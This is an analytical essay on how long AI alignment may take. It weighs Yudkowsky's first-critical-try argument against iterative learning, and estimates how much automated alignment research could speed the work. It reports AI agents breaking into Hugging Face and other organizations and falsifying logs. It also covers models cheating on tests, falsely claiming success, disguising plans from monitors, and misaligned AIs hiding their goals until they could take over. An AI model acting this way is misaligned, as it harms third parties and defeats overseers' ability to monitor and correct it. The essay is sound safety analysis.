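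The careful project might stop at a task-limited AGI, which could save it some of the work of reaching superintelligence. But Yudkowsky expected care to add more work than this would save, because careful programmers would have to do by hand much of what a careless project leaves to a self-improving AI.

### What careful engineering costs

Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering. He lists demands that, as far as he knows, usually add at least 50% to development time. They include safety of any kind, working the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance, withstanding strong forces, and never failing catastrophically. He thinks it would be unusual for a project to face two of these demands and need less than 50% more time. An AGI project plausibly faces all of them.

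Some of his examples are about the extra time that safety takes. Engineers can't repair a space probe after launch, so they check and test it much more beforehand. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep their code small and review each piece of it, which he guesses adds well over 50% to the time per feature. In cryptography, an amateur can write a cipher they believe is secure with far less effort than the whole field puts into making sure a channel really is secure.

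Other examples are about money. Yudkowsky says that NASA has produced almost entirely bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. But if the money pays for many reviewers working in parallel, the calendar time may grow by much less. The two Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s cost about $1 billion, or roughly $7 billion today. A second probe insures against losing the first and adds a lot to the cost, but engineers can build two similar probes at once. Evidence that safety is expensive is therefore weaker evidence that it takes a long time.

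The Mars Observer probe offers a rough check on how much time safety adds. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, says the probe was approved in October 1984 and launched in September 1992, seven years and eleven months later. This fits his rule if a careless version could have been ready in five years and eleven months. That's plausible, but nobody built a careless version, and some of the time may have gone to things other than safety. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, so any extra care taken wasn't enough to prevent its loss.

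Yudkowsky also describes where the extra time would go in an AI project. Because nobody knows in advance which part will fail, engineers have to strengthen every part. He compares this to the Space Shuttle, whose builders didn't know that the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would be the part that failed. A careful project would:

- let the AI optimize only small pieces of itself that people don't need to understand fully;
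- keep the AI off rented computers, so that no outside company has its code and it isn't in close contact with the internet;
- build a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one;
- have people approve every major step, which limits how fast the AI can work;
- stop and find the cause when something strange happens, when a careless project would try patches until the system ran again.

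Developers have since adopted measures similar to some of these. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now thinks it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It monitors all internal use where the models have tools, and it has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape its containment. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Yudkowsky's list was therefore a fairly good guide to the kinds of extra work, though this doesn't confirm his figure for how long the work takes.

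One difficulty for his comparison is that a careless company also has to do some of the alignment work. Customers won't pay for a chatbot that ignores instructions, so training it to follow them is part of building the product. The more alignment customers demand, the smaller the gap between the two projects. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by counting "real value alignment" as additional to training an AI to obey orders. How much additional work there is depends on the target. Customers might pay for a lot of the work needed for an AGI that follows its operator's intent, but they are less likely to pay for CEV.

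He also argues that people underestimate how long projects take. Early AI researchers gave computer vision to students as a summer project. In an experiment he recalls, students estimated how long their work would take and gave practically the same answer for the best case as for the average case. The work usually took slightly longer than their worst case. This is a good reason to expect alignment to take longer than planned. It is weaker support for the 50%, since people underestimate capability projects as well. If a careless project and a careful one both take twice as long as planned, the ratio between them stays the same, although the gap in years doubles.

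### The delays of 2026

AI companies began to delay their most advanced work over safety in the summer of 2026, and the lengths of some of these delays are known. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the pause lasted two weeks, and Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

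In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorization. It paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

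Anthropic followed on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the training delay at six weeks, which Anthropic is using to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models against theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

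Apart from the holds with no stated end, these delays are weeks long, while Yudkowsky's claim is about months or years. But the companies measured the delays against their own earlier plans, which already included safety work that a project cutting every corner would have left out. The time spent on that work doesn't show up as a pause. None of these companies has finished building an aligned AGI, so nobody can add up the delays yet. A developer can also make the extra time as short as it likes by doing less safety work, so a two-week pause counts against the claim only if the project goes on to have more than a 25% chance of success.

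A delay of a few weeks can also add substantially to development time. If a developer needs six months to produce each new generation of models, a six-week delay adds about 23% to the time for one generation. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add about 8%, but if AI research shortened a generation to four weeks, the same wait would add 50%. These figures may be too high, because staff can do other useful work during a pause and OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training.

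A careful project would most clearly refute the claim that safety adds years if it reached AGI only slightly later than a careless one with the same resources, and its AGI turned out to be aligned. The careless project would be too dangerous to run, but developers could instead publish how much calendar time their safety requirements added to each generation of models, and outsiders could check how those models behaved in use. If the requirements kept adding about 10% and the models produced no serious surprises, the claim would look wrong, at least for systems of that capability. So far the surprises have continued. OpenAI's September incident came within weeks of its August pause, so whatever the company fixed in August was not enough.

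### A century with retries, three centuries without

Yudkowsky's main worry is that developers could not try again after a fatal mistake with AGI, and adding several years to every project would not remove it. In his 2022 list of the dangers of AGI, he says that people would solve alignment in a hundred years if they could go back four years and try again each time an AGI destroyed everything.

He expects the methods that work to be simple once people know them. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example is the activation function, a small part of a neural network. For decades, most researchers used a complicated one, the sigmoid, which passed training signals poorly through many layers. They later found that a much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns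 negative ones into zero, worked far better. People could have used it from the beginning, but it took a long time and many failed networks to learn that they should.

Yudkowsky and Soares added a second estimate in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They think that even after 300 years of theoretical work, researchers would very likely agree on a wrong answer if they couldn't see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter. They compare this to the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth, which scholars held for centuries and gave up only after Galileo used a telescope to see moons going around Jupiter.

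In these estimates, having too little time is a separate problem from having no feedback. In a discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter explained the difference using the example of an asteroid headed for Earth. If people can send several missions to deflect it and see the result of each, their main problem is time. But if their only defense is a shield close to Earth, they can't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives, no matter how early they finish building it.

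Yudkowsky thinks alignment is short of both time and feedback, and that either shortage would be terrifically dangerous on its own. If he's right, "alignment will take 30 years" leaves out an essential point, what people could test during those years. Delaying AGI by 30 years would give people more time, but it would improve feedback only if they used the delay to find evidence that applies to superintelligence.

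Neither the 100 years nor the 300 comes from a calculation. The astronomical example can also support a more hopeful view, because a better instrument showed Galileo that the old theory was wrong, with no catastrophe needed. Tools for seeing what happens inside a neural network might likewise expose mistakes in alignment without a catastrophe. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that much of his remaining hope was in such tools, because they could reveal a failure while people still had time to stop it.

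Yudkowsky's 2022 list contains two objections to relying on these tools. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad plans, they may partly be selecting for bad plans that are harder to detect. And developers could know that one model is planning to kill people and still not know how to build a stronger model that isn't. These are serious limits on what a developer could do with the tools, but they don't show that the evidence has to come from a disaster.

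### Why tests on weaker systems might mislead

The argument about feedback depends on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Until then, people can run experiments and recover from their mistakes. A large enough mistake on a critical try would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on AIs that couldn't kill everyone and then rely on those methods for one that could.

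In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky uses the loss of NASA's Mars Observer probe to show how a good test can miss an important difference between test and flight conditions. The best guess is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel vapor during the eleven-month flight, and that the vapor built up in the pipes in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but that wouldn't have reproduced eleven months of leaking in zero gravity. NASA's engineers also understood the relevant physics very well, whereas nobody understands much of what happens inside a large language model.

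The Viking 1 lander shows why engineers can't always count on fixing mistakes later. Its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years of operation on Mars, they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An AGI that accepts corrections from its operators is safer than one that doesn't, but an error in the part that accepts corrections could be impossible to fix.

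Unlike a space probe, an AI might be able to tell whether it's being tested. Yudkowsky compares testing such an AI to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust him with a billion. A misaligned AI has good reason to behave well until it can defeat people, just as a thief has good reason to return the ten dollars.

His 2022 list gives further reasons why an alignment method might stop working as systems become more capable. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a slightly wrong goal that still earns high scores. He therefore expects capability to carry over to new situations better than alignment does. He sees the same pattern in human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but once people were capable enough to invent contraception, they used it to have fewer children.

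He accepts that researchers could try to produce a dangerous kind of failure early, in a weak system, so that they can study it. But they would have to foresee every important kind of failure, produce each one, and find solutions that still work on a much stronger system. If each of these steps had an 80% chance of success, given success at the steps before, the chance of succeeding at all three would be only about 51%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a research program can be likely to succeed at each step and still leave a large risk.

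### The case for learning as systems improve

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to the 2022 list, he argues that people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He expects plenty of feedback about what works, so researchers could make progress by trial and error, as in most other fields.

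Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people would learn nothing from weaker systems. The disagreement, as one of his defenders put it, is about whether they will learn enough. Several participants in the discussion of *Irretrievability* complained that his historical examples can't settle this question of degree. Mars Observer shows that evidence from tests is sometimes insufficient, but not how well evidence from one AI applies to the next.

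The case for optimism begins with the fact that AI has improved gradually. Developers release a new model every few months, and each one usually resembles the one before. One commenter suggested treating a "first try" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit meets conditions that no earlier rocket has met, but if ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts safely to a space station, the eleventh flight is hardly a first try. If each AI model differs only a little from the last, the critical one may be more like that eleventh flight.

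Weaker models may also show their faults openly. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers chances to catch them and improve their own methods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their actions, and investigators found out. Marks thinks each level of capability carries some risk of a catastrophe that people couldn't recover from. But he expects work on weaker AIs to change that risk substantially, depending on how much time people have with those AIs, how well they use it, and how similar the next AIs are.

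People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try. Joe Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. Its engineers learned enough from safer situations to be fairly confident about the dangerous one. To show that this won't work for AI, Carlsmith says, one has to argue that the safer situations are too different from the dangerous one, and not only that failure would be final.

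Carlsmith adds that people might avoid some critical tries. He distinguishes three cases: a single AI that could take over the world alone, a group of AIs that could do it by coordinating, and many AIs that could disempower humanity by each seeking power separately. He thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI can ever take over, by keeping power widely distributed and improving their defenses. Groups of AIs are harder to guard against, because people may need some powerful AIs to protect them from others. If the AIs seek power separately over a long period, people have more time to notice and correct each one.

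Yudkowsky answers that a plan for avoiding ruin can fail, and nobody would get to try again if it did. He also expects several superintelligences to make agreements with each other that leave people out. His first answer is correct, but it applies to any plan, including a good one. The argument that this plan is likely to fail therefore depends on his second answer, or on some other specific reason to think the defenses won't hold.

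The commenter from the AI Futures Project expects several critical tries, because each generation of AIs will help to build the next. If the only problem were the usual overoptimism of people who run projects, he would give a single try about a two-thirds chance of success. Two independent tries would both succeed with a probability of 4/9, which leaves about a 56% chance of failure. Once he accounts for competitive pressure and how little people understand about AI, he estimates an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies race ahead on their present plans.

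Successive tries are probably not independent, though. A method that works on one generation might make the next one safe too. If success the first time guaranteed success the second time, the chance of failure would stay at one-third. The commenter's calculation therefore depends on how well alignment methods carry over between generations, which is also what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

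He also doubted that a company on the brink of very rapid progress would pause for a year to test its systems, though he thought it might accept a month. The 2026 pauses of known length are close to a month. The length of a pause matters to both sides because learning by iteration takes time. A warning is useful only if developers understand it and change their methods before they build a system with which the next mistake would be fatal.

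### What the failures so far can show

People have survived all the failures so far, and developers have learned from some of them. Nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. OpenAI changed how it contains its models during training. Christiano's side would expect this pattern, in which real failures do limited damage and lead to better practices.

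The same incidents also show how slowly lessons can spread, since companies can't learn from each other's mistakes until they know about them. KTVU lists Google among the companies whose AI broke into other companies during testing. Gemini did so in May, but Google reported it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

People's survival of these failures is weak evidence in the larger dispute. Yudkowsky also expects people to survive the failures of weak systems, since that is what he means by a system that isn't yet dangerous. Nobody could observe a failure that killed everyone, so every failure on record will be one that people survived, whether or not a fatal one is coming. The record would be stronger evidence if developers had predicted the failures, fixed them, and found that the fixes held in stronger models.

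### How the two sides expect methods to carry over

Christiano expects an alignment method that works on one model to mostly work on the next. New problems should usually appear first in a mild form, and developers should have time to fix each one before it becomes dangerous. Their forecasts of how a new model will behave should also become more accurate with practice.

Yudkowsky expects some problems to return after developers seem to have fixed them. He thinks a large gain in capability could break several safeguards at about the same time. He also expects some of the worst failures to have no mild version, because they begin only when an AI sees that it could defeat the people who control it. If he's right, developers could have a long record of improvement up to the first critical try.

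GPT-6.1 Astra fits parts of both views. etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports Jain as saying that the model had gone backward in two respects, so good behavior doesn't automatically carry over even from one version to the next. But OpenAI noticed the problem in its own tests and held the model back, which is how learning by iteration is supposed to work. One version isn't enough evidence to tell which pattern is usual.

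A better test would follow the same methods over several generations of models. Before training each new model, developers would commit to an alignment method and publish a forecast of how often the model will misbehave. Outsiders would then measure how often it does, including in tests where they have suppressed its ability to recognize a test, as Anthropic's researchers partly did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Christiano's view would gain support if the forecasts stayed accurate as the models became much more capable, and lose support if the forecasts became less accurate or if misconduct kept returning whenever the models couldn't tell they were being tested.

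To stay reliable over a long series of models, a method would need a very high chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, unless developers can repair it along the way. If that chance is 95% and each step is independent, the method has about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99%, it has about a 90% chance.

Even a perfect record of good behavior would come only from models that couldn't have taken over. One commenter on *Irretrievability*, arguing from experience with forecasting, said that anyone who expects one future step to differ from all the earlier ones needs a specific argument. Yudkowsky's argument is that an AI with bad goals has a reason to change its behavior once it can take over. But an AI that got good goals from training would not have this reason, so its behavior need not change at that point. Much therefore depends on whether researchers can find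 out what an AI's goals are while it is still too weak to act on them.

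## The case that AI systems will shorten the work to years

The long estimates for alignment assume that people do most of the research. If AI systems could do it instead, the work might take only years, even if Soares and Yudkowsky are right about how much thinking it needs. The plan is to align one AI system that is good at alignment research, then have many fast copies of it do the rest.

People would then align a system about as capable as they are, that system would help align a slightly more capable one, and so on, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence directly. Porter relied on the same idea when he hoped that AI would help complete the theory of CEV.

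### OpenAI's four-year plan

The best-known version of this case is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast computing power to scale up that system's work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

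To train the first system, the team would use AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. It would then check that the system was aligned by automating the search for bad behavior and for worrying patterns inside the network. To test the whole procedure, the team would train some misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

OpenAI's target was a superintelligence that follows human intent, which is less demanding than CEV. But solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers, so the four years had to include time for people to check the solution. Leike discussed the deadline and how to make the first automated researcher trustworthy in AXRP's July 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

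The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the team's work into its other research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never fulfilled the 20% pledge and that five people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's account.

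The team never got the resources it had planned on, so this history doesn't show whether four years would have been enough. But it shows that any timetable relying on large amounts of computing power is vulnerable, because a company has to keep choosing to use its chips for alignment rather than to train its next product.

### Leike's case in 2026

In January 2026 Leike, who now works at Anthropic, explained in *Alignment is not solved* why he was more optimistic than ever. He wrote that researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They can read and understand what such a model does because alignment is their own field. And if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a system with the same ability can too.

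His optimism came mostly from the progress of 2025. Anthropic measures alignment with an auditing model, which puts another model in a difficult situation meant to make it misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. A third model grades the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was much better aligned than Claude Opus 4, released in May. OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too.

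Leike also partly answered the worry that models behave well only because they recognize tests. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 better at recognizing tests, and removed that data. The finished model recognized fewer tests and also misbehaved less. If its good behavior had depended on recognizing tests, it would probably have misbehaved more.

Good audit scores still didn't rule out serious misconduct, such as the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Leike had called the audits the best available measure but a very imperfect one. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview of its writer's intuitions, similarly says that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes.

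By the time Leike wrote, Claude was writing almost all of the Anthropic alignment team's research code and reading most of the transcripts the researchers needed to examine. In an informal poll, the team's managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. To make up for the lost staff, the tools have to make the remaining staff at least 11% to 33% more productive (1/0.9 and 1/0.75). The gain was useful but far from tenfold, although the models have improved since.

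Leike expects research taste, the judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing, to be the hardest part to automate. He says it takes up very little of his team's time, and that a model with poor taste could try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. He also admits that his team spent much of 2025 on tasks where good work is hard to recognize, and made little progress. He describes all of today's alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still understand what the models produce.

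### What automated researchers have managed

Anthropic has tested AI systems on the measurable part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to fix. These included deception, sycophancy (for example, giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees) and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful.

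For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to a monitor. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents could study each other's results before trying again. The rules forbade copying the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

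A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the distance to perfect behavior that it covered. If a method covers 80% of the distance on one benchmark and 5% on another, its score is √(0.80 × 0.05), or 20%, whereas an ordinary average would be 42.5%. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

On all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's behavior on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers then selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap to perfect behavior.

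Anthropic also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the agents, unlike the people, could see their results and improve on them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved behavior and preserved the model's general abilities, a problem that a researcher might have fixed after seeing one result. The agents' top score is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of their lead is due to luck.

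The experiment is better evidence about the cost and number of attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. On problems with good benchmarks, a developer could run hundreds of agent attempts for the price of a few human ones.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on an audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. This is a small example of the step the whole plan has to repeat, in which a system aligns a more capable successor. However, people had already decided which ten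 failures to look for.

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

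They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use. When AI reviewers pointed out basic faults, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

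Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or its software.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the tasks probably explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge whether they had learned anything. The long chains of research that Soares describes mostly require that kind of judgment.

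OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organization. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as such figures suggest.

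OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says it could also work on alignment. If OpenAI meets that date, the system will arrive about eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline for solving the whole problem, and its work on alignment will still be to come.

### How much time the speed-up saves

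Suppose alignment needs a chain of research that would take people 25 years, as in Soares's toy model. Also suppose that AI systems take over 80% of the work at every stage and do it ten times as fast, while people do the other 20%, checking the results, at their old speed. The AI systems' share then takes 2 years instead of 20, and the human share still takes 5, so the project takes 7 years.

If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the 25-year project takes 25 × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) years. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

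| Share of the work that is human checking | Years, with AI ten times as fast | Years, if the AI's part took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 7 | 5 |
| 40% | 11.5 | 10 |
| 60% | 16 | 15 |

At 20%, people's checking takes five of the seven years. Making the AI a hundred times as fast as people would cut the total to 5.2 years. Halving the checking would cut it further, even with the slower AI. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will take up more of people's effort and become the bottleneck.

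The share could change from 20%. If AI systems can help people check results twice as fast, the project takes 4.5 years. But if AI research needs twice as much checking as human research did, because its mistakes are less familiar or there is more of it to read, the project takes 12. One reader of Leike's essay argued that people would have to check more than a few decisions about taste, because a model that writes an experiment makes dozens of small judgments about what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organize the code, and any of them could be wrong.

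Experiments also take time, however fast the researcher thinks. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some dangerous failures may appear only when a model works alone for days, and testing one possible fix could then take many such runs. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

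This could undo the benefit of automation even if both kinds of research speed up. Suppose people working alone would take 26 years to build AGI and 25 to solve alignment, so that alignment is finished first. Now suppose AI systems do most of both jobs at ten times human speed, but people still have to do the checking, which is 5% of the work in capability research and 20% in alignment. AGI then takes 3.8 years and alignment takes 7, so alignment is finished about three years after AGI, even though automation shortened the alignment work by 18 years.

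### Mistakes that look like results

An AI that speeds up research can also make matters worse if people believe its mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. In their version of the plan, each generation of AI agents helps estimate how likely it is that the next generation is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new generation to work, including on evaluating its successor. A mistaken estimate could therefore lead developers to use a misaligned system to help make the next one.

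The estimate is especially hard to check because researchers can't put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well it applies to those situations. Then they have to combine many such pieces of evidence, which may share the same flaw.

Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they rely on the same false assumption and always fail together, the chance is 10%. An assessment that treated the tests as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of 100, even if each test were as reliable as its makers claim.

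Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse with AI researchers, partly because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same errors. Training also rewards work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice. Some will be errors a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

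They also cite errors that are easier to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. A person who knows that the task is impossible can tell at once that such a claim is false, but in open research nobody knows in advance which questions have an answer.

A misaligned automated researcher could deliberately mislead people. Even if it weren't capable of taking over the world, it could give its own goals to the successor it helps to train. Chen and colleagues monitored their agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. However, the agents weren't trying very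 hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks present models are mostly well aligned and calls automation "a very good plan". But he gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hardest problems themselves in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). Automation will be gradual, so people may still have much of the work to do when those problems arrive. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them first. In a race, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end. And people who have never worked on the hard problems won't know what to ask of the AI or how well it is doing.

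That last reason also affects the speed-up calculation. The people who check the work have to be experts, and they become experts by doing research, which takes time. If AI systems do all the research for several years, fewer people may be able to judge it.

Hubinger doesn't think the automated researcher has to be perfectly aligned. Developers can try to arrange its work so that a misaligned model would find it very hard to sabotage, an approach called control. He expects control to yield useful research from fairly misaligned models, at least over some range of capability. While models are in that range, developers could try to solve the problems that control can't handle.

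### Where checking is easier than discovering

Supporters of automation can reply that it's usually easier to check an answer than to find one. If this is true of alignment, a few people could supervise an enormous amount of AI research, and the human share in the calculation could be well below 20%.

In mathematics and much of programming, work is easier to check than to produce. Computers can check formal proofs, so an AI could produce thousands of pages of them without using much human time. But a proof about alignment starts from definitions, and a computer can't confirm that a definition of "harm" or "what people want" matches what its author meant, so a person still has to read the definitions carefully.

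Checking is also fairly easy for faults that researchers can measure, such as the ten in Chen and colleagues' study. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so researchers need several benchmarks and at least one that the agents can't see. They also have to know that a fault exists before they can write a benchmark for it.

The evidence is mixed for research papers. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents couldn't produce a paper free of those faults. This suggests that finding faults was easier than avoiding them. But both papers were poor, so we can't tell from the study whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. The reviewers also mixed the most serious faults with many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight.

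Researchers can make some harder questions checkable by creating cases where they know the answer. For example, they can train a model to have a hidden goal, then see whether a new method devised by an AI can find it. Hubinger recommends this, and OpenAI's 2023 plan included it. Researchers can test a method this way without understanding how it works. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in a much more capable system.

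Checking is much less reliable when people have to decide what all the evidence means. Experts already disagree about which alignment plans would work, so some of them must find a mistaken argument convincing. An AI that produces many arguments makes this worse. Suppose it proposes 100 alignment plans, only one of which is sound, and reviewers accept the sound plan and reject 99% of the others. On average, they will still accept about one unsound plan, so about half of the plans they approve will be unsound.

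Leike answers that people can follow the work of a researcher no more capable than they are. This is a good answer for the first automated researchers, whose methods will probably be familiar and whose experiments people can repeat. It weakens with each generation, because later systems will use ideas that are harder to follow, and people will then depend on earlier systems to check the work. They would need good evidence that those earlier systems are reliable judges, which is also hard to check.

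How much time automation saves depends on the alignment target. For an AGI that does limited jobs or follows its operator's intent, researchers can measure many of the likely failures, and AI systems could plausibly turn decades of work into years. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) depends much more on philosophical questions, where people have trouble telling a sound argument from a persuasive one. If the work took 25 years and checking made up 60% of it, people would still need 15 years even if AI did the rest instantly.

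## Whether an AI's values last as the system changes

Using each generation of AI to help align the next works only if good values survive every step. An AI's values could change if it learns something that alters what its goal means, if developers retrain it, if it rewrites its own instructions, or if it builds a successor with slightly different goals. In 2013 Yudkowsky expected goal stability to need more sequential research than any other part of the problem, so its difficulty affects the whole alignment timeline.

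Omohundro argues that an agent with an explicit goal, such as a utility function written into its code, has a reason to keep that goal. But an agent can want to keep its goal and still lose it through a mistake, much as someone who wants to stay honest can take a job that slowly makes them less honest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, treats building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals over time as essentially the same problem. In both cases, the agent has to decide whether to trust a mind that may be much more capable than its current one.

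### Proving that a successor is safe

Theorists wanted proof because a self-improving AI might change itself very many times. If it makes a billion changes and the total risk of a fatal mistake has to stay below 1%, the average risk per change can be no more than about 1 in 100 billion. Nobody could run enough tests to show that the risk is that low. One participant in the early discussions said formally verified proof was the only way they knew for a person to become confident enough about most of the changes.

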